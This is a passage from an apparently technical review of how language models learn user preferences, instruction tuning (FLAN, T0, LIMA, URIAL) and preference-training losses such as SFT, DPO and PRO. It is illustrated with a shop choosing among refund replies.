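An earlier paper, *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), also found that preference examples in prompts worked poorly. It tested how well two models, Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B, could predict the survey answers of 22 demographic groups in the United States and of people in 14 countries. Adding 15 or 20 examples of a group's opinions to the prompt made the predictions worse than giving no information about the group, perhaps because the format was unlike anything in the models' training data.

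Their alternative was a small separate model that learns from some groups how to predict the opinions of other groups. It receives each answer and the group's score for it as a single unit, so the two can't be mismatched. It also receives no information about the order of the examples, which removes the problem that Lu and colleagues had found. On average it beat the next-best method by 7.1% for the US groups and 8.4% for the countries.

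When Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this method on their own three datasets, it scored only 50% to 57%, so attaching the score to the answer was evidently not enough on them. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older method, whose original tests used surveys with fixed answer options and larger underlying models.

### What chat models infer from past choices

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) adds some evidence on chat models, using two sets of choices that the team built. In one, fantasy characters choose among three actions in a game, and in the other, users with different tastes choose among four explanations. The team put 50 or 64 of one user's past choices in a small chat model's prompt and asked which option that user would pick next.

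Phi-4-Mini correctly predicted 45.5% of the characters' choices (chance is 33.3%) and 30.0% of the users' choices (chance is 25%). A reward model trained on the same choices reached 63.9% and 72.0%. Thonet and colleagues suggest that the chat models did badly because answering with an option's number is an unnatural task for them.

Past choices were more useful when the model had to write something new. A judge model compared Llama 3.2 3B's outputs with and without the choices in the prompt, and preferred the ones written with the choices 73.6% of the time for the game and 66.3% for the explanations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the users' choices did about equally well, at 69.7% and 68.3%. A model can therefore benefit from examples of a user's taste even if it predicts that user's choices poorly. The experiment doesn't show whether the rejected answers contributed anything.

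People often reveal a preference by complaining about a draft rather than by choosing between two. In *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn from such feedback. Their benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. The same user can want different things in different situations. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to emphasize classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another.

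Given a new request, each model had to work out which preference applied. Of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. About 49% of what it inferred was correct, and it found about 65% of what the user wanted, for a combined F1 score of 55.8 out of 100. When the prompt contained only the relevant conversations, its score rose to 76.3. Models also did better when the relevant conversations came near the end of the history.

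Kim and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's poor answers and found that in 86% of them, the model had applied a preference that belonged to a different situation. Summarizing each conversation first helped weaker models but did little for strong ones.

The models were much better at following a preference than at inferring one. When they had to write a response based on the history, their average scores from a judge ranged from 4.8 to 7.7 out of 10. When the prompt stated the preference, seven of the ten models scored above 9. All ten date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may be better at inferring preferences. Still, if the shop already knows why it prefers A to B, it should state the reason in the prompt as well as showing the pair.

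### Using comparisons to choose a prompt

Sometimes nobody can explain the preference, and the shop has only a record of choices. A statistical program can then handle the comparisons and select an instruction for the language model. In October 2026, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas tested this with an AI tutor in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*. They wrote six system prompts, each for a different teaching style, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or a concise summary.

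Each student asks 24 questions. For every question, the program picks two of the six prompts, the language model writes an answer with each, and the student chooses between the two answers. The program then uses the Bradley-Terry model to update its estimate of what the student likes. For a new student, this estimate starts from patterns the program found among earlier students. It can also favour different styles for different questions, since a student may want a proof for one and numbered steps for another.

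Puech and colleagues measure success by regret, the value a student loses by seeing worse answers than the best one available. If $U^{*}$ is the value of the best of the six answers, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the values of the two on display, then

$$\text{regret} = 2U^{*} - U_1 - U_2$$

Suppose the best answer is worth 1.0 to a student and the second-best 0.9. If the program shows the second-best answer and one worth 0.6, the regret is 2 − 0.9 − 0.6, or 0.5. The program has to show two different answers, so even the best pair would have a regret of 0.1. The remaining 0.4 is the excess regret.

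On three groups of 350 new students with new topics, the program removed 44% to 48% of the excess regret that came from picking prompts at random. Showing everyone the same well-chosen pair removed only 5% to 22%. A version that learned from each student separately removed 27% to 30%, so a good part of the program's benefit came from what it had learned from earlier students. A method given each student's tastes in advance, within the limits of the same statistical model, removed 81% to 85%, so the program achieved a little over half of what was possible with that model.

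This approach avoids the weakness that the label swaps exposed. The statistical program handles the direction of each preference, and the language model only has to follow an instruction. But another language model simulated the students, and its choices matched those of two of the researchers 74% and 73% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time, so the simulation was reasonable by that standard. The experiment still doesn't show how satisfied real students would be.

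The shop probably wouldn't want to send an unhappy customer two replies and ask them to choose. It could get a simpler version of the same benefit by writing six system prompts, running each on old letters, and having staff choose between the replies. That would find the best of the six prompts, but if they all produce replies like B, comparing them won't produce one like A.

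## Instruction tuning and what it carries over to unseen tasks

A system prompt helps the shop only if the model can follow new instructions, since no developer trained it on this shop's refund policy. Instruction tuning is meant to produce that ability, and two projects in 2021 tested whether a tuned model can carry out tasks it wasn't trained on.

### FLAN: holding out whole kinds of task

Wei and colleagues at Google sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, reading comprehension and sentiment analysis. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which turn a raw example into an instruction with an answer. For a film review, the instruction might be to decide whether the review is positive. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, so the model might have to write a review instead of judging one.

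The team then fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion weights on all but one of the task clusters and tested it on the one left out. For the next cluster, they started again from the base model. To test whether the model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they excluded every dataset for that task from training, along with paraphrase detection, which was too similar. This is stricter than holding out a single dataset, since training on one set of film reviews would help with another.

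The tuned models, called FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. On 10 datasets, FLAN without examples beat GPT-3 with them. These counts use the prompt template that did best on a separate set of labelled examples, so they apply to users who have some correct answers to test their wording against. GPT-3 also had different original training, so the comparison with FLAN's own base model is more direct. Tuning helped on most datasets in that comparison too.

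Instruction tuning helped much less when the task was to finish a sentence. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tests, which covered common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to. Wei and colleagues suggest that instructions are largely redundant for these tasks because a base model already continues text.

Results on held-out tasks improved as the number of task clusters used for tuning rose from one to seven, with no sign of levelling off, although the sentiment cluster added little. Models with 68 and 137 billion weights did better on held-out tasks after tuning, but those with 8 billion or fewer did worse, possibly because learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up their capacity.

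Another experiment removed the instructions from training. One model was trained only on inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs" followed by its French translation. Another was trained with the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did far worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. The first comparison is a little unfair, because that model was tested with instructions but trained without any. But the second model still did worse than FLAN when it was tested with the kind of labels it had trained on. Training on many tasks apparently isn't enough unless the training includes instructions.

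Adding up to 16 few-shot examples to the prompt improved the instruction-tuned model FLAN's results on every task cluster and made them depend less on the choice of template.

### T0: varying the wording

Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, ran a similar test with a much smaller model. They collected prompts from 36 contributors at 24 institutions and encouraged the contributors to write in different styles. In one prompt, the user is an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two questions are similar enough to merge.

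The team trained a single model, T0, with 11 billion weights, and held out four kinds of task at once: judging whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the ending of a passage, and telling apart the meanings of a word. For each dataset they reported the median score over all prompts instead of the best score. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 was 16 times larger and its developers had probably tuned their prompts.

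The two exceptions, HellaSwag and Winogrande, can both be presented as unfinished sentences, a format on which FLAN had also performed poorly. Removing the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts raised T0's median accuracy from 34% to 58%, so a redundant instruction can lower accuracy. Removing them from the Winogrande prompts made little difference.

T0 provides better evidence than FLAN about sensitivity to wording. Increasing the training prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the gap between good and bad wordings on 7. Adding prompts that reversed the task narrowed the gap further on 8. Adding training datasets raised the median more consistently than it narrowed the gap. Going from 39 training datasets to 49 raised the median on all five datasets checked but narrowed the gap on only one. Going from 49 to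 55 raised all five medians again and narrowed the gap on two.

A model seems to become less sensitive to wording mainly through training on varied wordings, and training on more tasks is no substitute. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) describes several later methods that build on this by training a model on different phrasings of the same instruction.

A narrow gap can also result from poor performance. The T0 paper tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on a task with two possible answers. Nine of them produced a median accuracy of 53%, with the middle half of the results spanning only 1.3 points. Its accuracy varied little because it was guessing almost every time. Similarly, a model that ignores the shop's request for kindness won't be sensitive to how the shop phrases it.

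### Why small models gained in one study and lost in the other

| | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 137 billion | 11 billion |
| Held out | One cluster at a time, with a new model for each | Four kinds of task at once, with one model |
| Training prompts | Ten per dataset | About eight per dataset, more varied in style |
| Prompt behind the main result | Best on labelled examples | Median of all prompts |
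| Against GPT-3 without examples | Better on 20 of 25 datasets | At least equal on 9 of 11 |
| Effect on small models | Harm at 8 billion weights and below | Gains even at 3 billion |

Sanh, Webson and colleagues offer two explanations for the last row. T0's base model was trained to fill gaps in text before it was trained to continue text, and it had separate parts for processing the prompt and generating the answer, whereas FLAN's was trained only to continue text. T0's prompts were also more varied, which might explain why extra prompts helped T0 but made almost no difference to FLAN.

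Neither team tested these explanations by changing one thing at a time, but later results make a fixed size limit unlikely. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) improved a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, the same type of model as FLAN, by tuning it on instructions. The comparison is loose because they tested conversation rather than held-out clusters, but it suggests that small models can benefit and that FLAN's losses came from its recipe or its weaker base models.

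### One correct answer or several acceptable ones

Most datasets in both projects had one correct answer, and many of the rest, such as translations, had a reference text to compare with. The shop's problem is different because A, B and C all give the correct decision.

T0 answered multiple-choice questions by calculating the probability of each option and taking the highest. If the shop entered its four replies as options, T0 would get full marks whenever A came first, whether B or D came second. (Training on good answers alone doesn't settle that order either.)

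The method is also biased towards short options, because longer replies tend to be less probable and the team didn't correct for length. This hardly matters when the options are "yes" and "no", but when they are whole replies, the curt C could score higher than A just because it is shorter.

The FLAN paper describes a related problem, in which a model can spread its probability over many ways of saying yes and so make the exact word "yes" look unlikely. The prompts for such questions therefore end with a list of the permitted answers. This wouldn't work for replies to a customer, because nobody could list every acceptable one. Comparing replies with a reference text wouldn't solve the problem either. If the reference were a refusal, a kind refusal in different words would lose points, while a copy of the reference with "can't" changed to "can" would lose hardly any.

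FLAN and T0 therefore provide good evidence that a tuned model can do a kind of task it hasn't practised, as long as someone describes the task, but almost no evidence about whether it will write B rather than C when it can't write A.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

By 2023, researchers disagreed about what instruction tuning adds to a model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means turning a base model into a helpful assistant. The hypothesis holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from its original training, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training.

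"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 examples. Most came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. Human judges then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, LIMA's answer was as good or better in 65% of cases.

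LIMA's test somewhat favored the model. The team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and 43 of the 50 prompts whose answers it examined by hand had a training example in a related format. The model failed 6 of those 50 prompts (12%). It failed 4 of 20 prompts (20%) that had no related example, but with so few prompts, the difference could easily be chance.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts and then checked, for each token, what its base model would have written next after the same text. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The larger differences mostly involved words that set the style, such as "However" and "Thank", or warnings and refusals.

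URIAL was an attempt to reproduce the effect of tuning with a prompt alone. It puts a list of rules and three example answers before the user's question. Each answer starts warmly, goes through the details and ends with a summary. On the team's own collection of 1,000 instructions, the untuned Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B did as well with this prompt as their official tuned versions, or better.

The token counts are less decisive than they look. At a match rate of 77.7%, the base model would have chosen a different token in about 13 places in a 60-token reply, and a single different token can change "I can't return your money" to "I can return your money". The base model also had the tuned model's text to continue at every step, so it never had to produce a good opening itself.

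*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much one token can matter. A tuned Llama 2 model correctly totalled a bakery bill at \$694. Its base model would have written an 8 in place of the 6, which was one of the few tokens on which the two models differed.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) supports the hypothesis in another way. It reports that tuned models tend to write longer answers, which combine information that a base model would spread over several attempts. When given examples and some hints about the content, base models wrote answers about as similar to the tuned models' answers as the tuned models' answers were to one another. Because the prompts included hints, this is weaker evidence about what examples alone can do. But the shop has seen the same tendency to put everything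 into one answer, since it gets too many replies like B.

### Do tuned models solve anything that base models can't?

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compared instruction tuning with giving examples in the prompt. They tuned 90 models, using versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters and following FLAN's method with 37 tasks. The tuned models tended to do well on the same tests as their base models did when given examples. The two sets of results were most similar on tests unlike the training tasks, and the tuned models solved none of those tests that the base models couldn't.

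The correlation is weaker evidence than that last result. If a base model scored 20, 40 and 60 on three tests and the tuned model scored 50, 70 and 90, the tests would rank in the same order for both models, even though tuning had added 30 points to each score. Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured correlation because the tuned models had seen far more examples, so comparing scores directly would have been unfair. Their result is consistent with the idea that original training determines which tasks are easy for a model, but tuning could still improve the model's performance on all of them.

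Tuning also seemed to help most on tasks close to the training data. The trend held when the team controlled the choice of training tasks, but it wasn't statistically significant with only two target tasks. If the trend is real, a shop that writes unusual letters may not get the full benefit of a model's general training.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) searched seven pairs of base and tuned models for a direction in the activations that corresponds to using analogies. The direction was present in every base model, but its influence on the output before tuning ranged from almost none in Gemma 2 to nearly complete in Qwen 2.5. Tuning may therefore connect an existing feature to behaviour in one model and add little in another. The study covers only one rhetorical habit, though, and Gemma's base models follow instructions so poorly that the weak effect there may not be specific to analogies.

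### Putting examples in the prompt or training on them

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on a wider range of models. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10. The table compares base models given the URIAL prompt to official tuned versions.

| Model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
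|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first answer, URIAL scored higher than the tuned version only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in the original study. The tuned version scored higher with the other seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested, including four not in the table. On follow-up questions, the tuned version scored higher with every model. Part of that gap arose because URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. Adding them raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

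Much of URIAL's success also came from how the software picks tokens. When it always took the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. At more random settings the base model got much worse, while the tuned model hardly changed. Tuning also makes the less likely tokens acceptable, a benefit that a count of matching first choices would not measure.

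Extra examples improved scores on the first answer, but the gains stopped after 10 to 30 examples. With three extra examples that the team picked for their effect on the score, Llama 3.1 8B reached 7.81, not far below the tuned model's 8.27. The 7.81 is probably slightly too high because the team used the same benchmark to choose the examples and to report the result.

The content of the examples also mattered. Min and colleagues had found that random labels barely harmed classification, but open-ended replies were more sensitive. When Zhao and colleagues moved each answer to the next question, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 6.95 to 5.69 with three examples, and from 7.81 to 2.13 with six. Showing three answers without their questions worked almost as well as showing both (6.83). The model could evidently pick up the style from answers alone, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would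 predict, but wrongly matched pairs gave it a bad pattern to copy.

Official tuned models were trained on far more than three examples, and often on comparisons too, so the table can't show whether prompting or tuning makes better use of an example. The team therefore gave both methods the same examples. With Mistral 7B v0.2, the two did equally well on first answers up to about 50 examples, and tuning did better with more. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best score. On follow-ups, tuning was better throughout, even though the examples contained none.

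*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern. In its experiments, three examples in the prompt worked as well as tuning on 5,000. With more examples, tuning kept improving while prompting got worse. For a shop with a handful of good replies, the prompt is the better place to start. A shop with thousands has more reason to tune, especially if customers write back.

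Instruction tuning can be combined with few-shot examples, and tuned models usually get more out of the examples than base models do. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) prompted Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 32 examples to detect illicit promotion, and the tuned versions beat the base versions in all three families. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B sorted bank customers' questions at close to chance level with one to five examples per category. It had begun to improve by 50 to 70 examples per category, but the tuned version was still well ahead.

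### When better style hides worse answers

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) argued that instruction tuning could make a model less accurate. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which freezes them and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA mainly changed the first few tokens of each sentence, and training it on 326 times as much data brought no clear improvement. Full fine-tuning changed the whole answer and often introduced errors. Some of the false details came from training examples on similar subjects.

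In one study, LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples produced more factual and useful answers than full fine-tuning on 326,000. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning added no knowledge and could damage what the model already had. But they used open datasets and models from 2023, mainly Llama 2. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 2 7B beat all the models the researchers tuned, so better tuning was clearly possible. The study covered general chat, and the researchers warned against applying its findings to fine-tuning for a particular skill.

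On particular skills, more data does help. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on mathematics, coding and other tasks. Performance $P$ grew with the number of training examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 4, for example, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as much data. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it kept rising beyond the first few examples, contrary to the strongest reading of the hypothesis. The team sorted the mistakes by type and found that 100 examples fixed most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

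They then trained one version of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time.

This weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, which relied on preferences between answers. If judges reward style that heavily, a model that has learned only style will look as if it has learned everything. But on questions that required combining several facts, the judge preferred the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%.

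Chen, Perin and colleagues tried to measure how much of tuning is style. They took base versions of Llama 2 and trained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, to imitate the tuned version. They reasoned that this could change how the model phrases an answer but not how it works one out, because the earlier layers stayed the same. Training the last layer reproduced all of tuning's improvement in safety, an average of 78% of its improvement in truthfulness, and 58% of its improvement in mathematics.

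URIAL's three examples helped less with mathematics, recovering about 6% of the improvement with the 7-billion-weight model and 43% with the 13-billion one. But they almost eliminated harmful answers. URIAL lowered the 7-billion base model's harm score from 3.84 to 1.29, close to the tuned model's score of 1, while tuning on LIMA's examples raised it to 4.63. A model tuned to be helpful with too few examples of refusing may also help with harmful requests. A shop that tunes a model only on letters where the customer got what they wanted could have a similar problem.

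### How much information does adaptation need?

Part of the dispute comes from words such as "knowledge" and "superficial", which each side can define to suit itself. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a length in bits. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

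$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ with access to } \theta \ge \delta\}$$

A task's complexity at a given target is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If a 500-byte prompt gets 70% of problems right and nothing shorter does, the complexity at 70% is 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits. The hypothesis then becomes a claim that a short program with access to a pretrained model can get good results on many tasks that would be complex without it.

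The results supported this version of the claim. None of the three base models solved more than 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, training on a few examples at medium lengths, and storing new weights at the longest.

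This is also consistent with the critics' findings, because reaching most of the performance can take very little information even if the last few points take a great deal. Chen, Perin and colleagues' last-layer method was neither short nor especially accurate by this measure, so what it failed to reproduce wasn't necessarily deep.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured the effect of developers' later training. The base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score, 58.4%. After the developers' further training, the best score rose to 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte scored little better. That training had included practice problems for the same test, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

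The lengths are upper bounds, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the finished program, not the data and computing time used to find it. The shop's order of its four replies takes less than five bits to record, and its rules fit in a few hundred bytes. A tiny change to a prompt or a model may be all the shop needs, but finding that change may still take thousands of labelled examples.

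## Training on the best answer compared with training on a ranking

If the shop collects thousands of labelled examples, its staff could save only the best reply to each old letter, or all four replies ranked from best to worst. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the best reply is simpler, but it doesn't use the ranking.

### Two models that SFT on A can't tell apart

Imagine two models that write nothing but A, B, C and D, with these probabilities:

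| Model | A | B | C | D | SFT loss on A | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 3.84 |

Model 2 gives away money five times as often as model 1. Both models still have the same SFT loss on A, −log 0.60 ≈ 0.51, because that loss depends only on the probability of A.

The last column is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the order A, B, C, D, using each model's probabilities as the weights. For model 1, A comes first with probability 0.60, B comes next with probability 0.25/0.40, and C comes before D with probability 0.10/0.15. The product is 0.25, so the loss is 1.39. For model 2, the three factors are 0.60, 0.05/0.40 and 0.10/0.35, the product is 0.021, and the loss is 3.84. The first factor is the same for both models, so the whole difference in loss comes from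 the order of B, C and D.

How a model ranks the other replies matters only because it doesn't always write A, as it would if SFT drove its loss to zero. Real models spread their probability over many wordings, and some letters have no reply that is correct, kind and brief at once. The argument against SFT is therefore that training on A alone doesn't direct the remaining probability towards B rather than D.

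### How DPO learns from a pair

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, with no separate reward model and no new answers generated during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is to earn a high reward $r$ without moving far from a starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

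The second average measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to calculate, but solving for the reward shows a way round it:

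$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, now takes the place of $\pi^*$. Let $m_w$ be its probability for the preferred answer $y_w$ divided by the starting model's, and $m_l$ the same ratio for the rejected answer $y_l$. The loss for the pair is then

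$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log m_w - \beta \log m_l\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a difference in reward into a probability.

Before training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training on "A is better than D" doubles the probability of A and halves that of D, the loss falls to 0.41 with $\beta$ at 0.5. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it gives more weight to pairs whose implied rewards are in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

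The loss would also be 0.41 if the probability of A fell to half its original value and that of D fell to an eighth. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and the model can improve that ratio while writing A less often.

### Where each method would end up

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with unlimited data and perfect training, SFT would give each answer a probability equal to its share of the training data, regardless of how the model behaved before. Under the same conditions, DPO and RLHF would instead reweight the probabilities the starting model already assigns.

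Suppose the starting model tends to ramble, and the shop's preferences follow the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| SFT on A alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DPO or RLHF, $\beta$ = 1 | 23.5% | 58.8% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| DPO or RLHF, $\beta$ = 0.25 | 75.7% | 23.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

In theory, SFT does best here. With $\beta$ at 1, even perfect preference training leaves B more likely than A, because the model's earlier tendency to choose B outweighs the preference for A. The case for rankings therefore has to rest on how the methods perform in real training, where data is limited and the model never reaches either optimum.

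*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that the preferred answer's probability goes to 1 as the SFT loss goes to zero, whereas a DPO loss going to zero guarantees only that the rejected answer's probability goes to 0. The preferred answer need not become likely. In the paper's counterexample, three answers start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only comparison ranks the first above the second. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, even though the preferred answer has become less likely.

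If those three answers were A, B and D, the shop's model would wrongly refund 80% of customers and still have a loss of zero, because nobody had compared D with anything. A ranking that includes D fixes this problem, but not for other bad replies that nobody thought to include.

Something like this drift happens in practice. Yin and colleagues tracked the probabilities of 500 sets of answers while they trained three small coding models. SFT raised the probability of the preferred answers. DPO lowered the probability of every kind of answer they tracked, including the preferred ones, though the rejected ones fell most. Following earlier work, they think the lost probability moves to whatever output was already most likely.

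From this they predicted that SFT alone would be enough when a program can verify the best answer, and that DPO after SFT would help when an answer better than the training example might exist. Results from six models with 1 to 7 billion weights supported the first prediction. On code correctness, models trained with SFT got at least one of five attempts right on 6.2% to 27.0% of problems, depending on the model, compared with 2.6% to 25.4% with DPO. Adding DPO after SFT never raised the score.

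The second half has weaker support. For efficient code, adding DPO raised the share of problems solved efficiently for four of the six models, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two of the 500 test problems. For simple code, it lowered the equivalent score for five of the six. Among programs that worked, DPO usually raised the share that were efficient, so it seems to have improved style but made the code somewhat less likely to be correct. The shop wouldn't want kinder replies if they came with more wrongful refunds.

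### Three ways to put a ranking into SFT

The two-model example shows a limit of training on A alone. SFT might still teach a model a ranking, because the shop can change the training data without changing the loss.

One way is to vary how often each answer appears in the training data. If the shop trains on 60 copies of A, 25 of B, 10 of C and 5 of D, the optimum is exactly model 1. The average SFT loss on this data is 1.03 for model 1 and 1.36 for model 2, so SFT now distinguishes them. The drawback is that this trains the shop's model to give away money 5% of the time.

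Some ranking losses have the same flaw. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) trains directly on the ranking loss from the two-model example, plus a penalty for leaving the starting model. The paper proves that, without the penalty, the loss is lowest when each answer's probability is proportional to its weight. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the model would write D 7% of the time, just as it would after SFT on 8 copies of A, 4 of B, 2 of C and 1 of D. Lowering one of the method's settings from 1 to 0.5 sharpens the distribution and reduces D to about 1%.

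The shop could also label each reply with its quality. It would train the model to write A after the words "a good reply" and D after "a bad reply", and then always ask for a good one. This still uses the ordinary SFT loss, but the model learns from the bad replies without being trained to write them in normal use. A method called Chain of Hindsight works in a similar way.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, tested this approach as a baseline with LLaMA-7B. Its answers received an average reward-model score of 45.00, against 48.83 for plain SFT on the preferred answers. This is only one comparison, run by the developers of a competing method on a base model from 2023. A stronger model might benefit more, because the approach relies on the model understanding what the labels mean.

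The third way is to make ranking itself the task. The prompt contains a letter and four replies, and the target answer is "A, B, C, D". SFT on thousands of these could teach a model the full order without a new loss function. But the model would learn to judge replies, and its probability of writing A in answer to a letter might hardly change. Chen and colleagues, who studied ranking accuracy, similarly note that any model trained to classify answers well may still write poor text. The shop could get some use out of such a judge by generating several replies and letting it pick one.

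The limit therefore lies mostly in the data. A dataset of only the best answers has no information about how the other answers rank, but richer SFT data can include it. The losses still differ in one way, because SFT lowers an answer's probability only by raising the probability of something else, while DPO trains directly against the answer that lost.

### PRO and losses for longer rankings

Rafailov and colleagues extend DPO to whole rankings by putting its implied rewards into the Plackett-Luce formula. With two answers, the result is ordinary DPO.

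Song and colleagues took a more direct route with Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO). It has no reference model. The score of an answer is the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

PRO then contrasts the best answer with all the others, drops it, contrasts the second-best with those that remain, and so on down the list. For answers numbered from best to worst, the loss is

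$$L_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{s(x, y^k)}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{s(x, y^i)}} + \lambda L_{\text{SFT}}(y^1)$$

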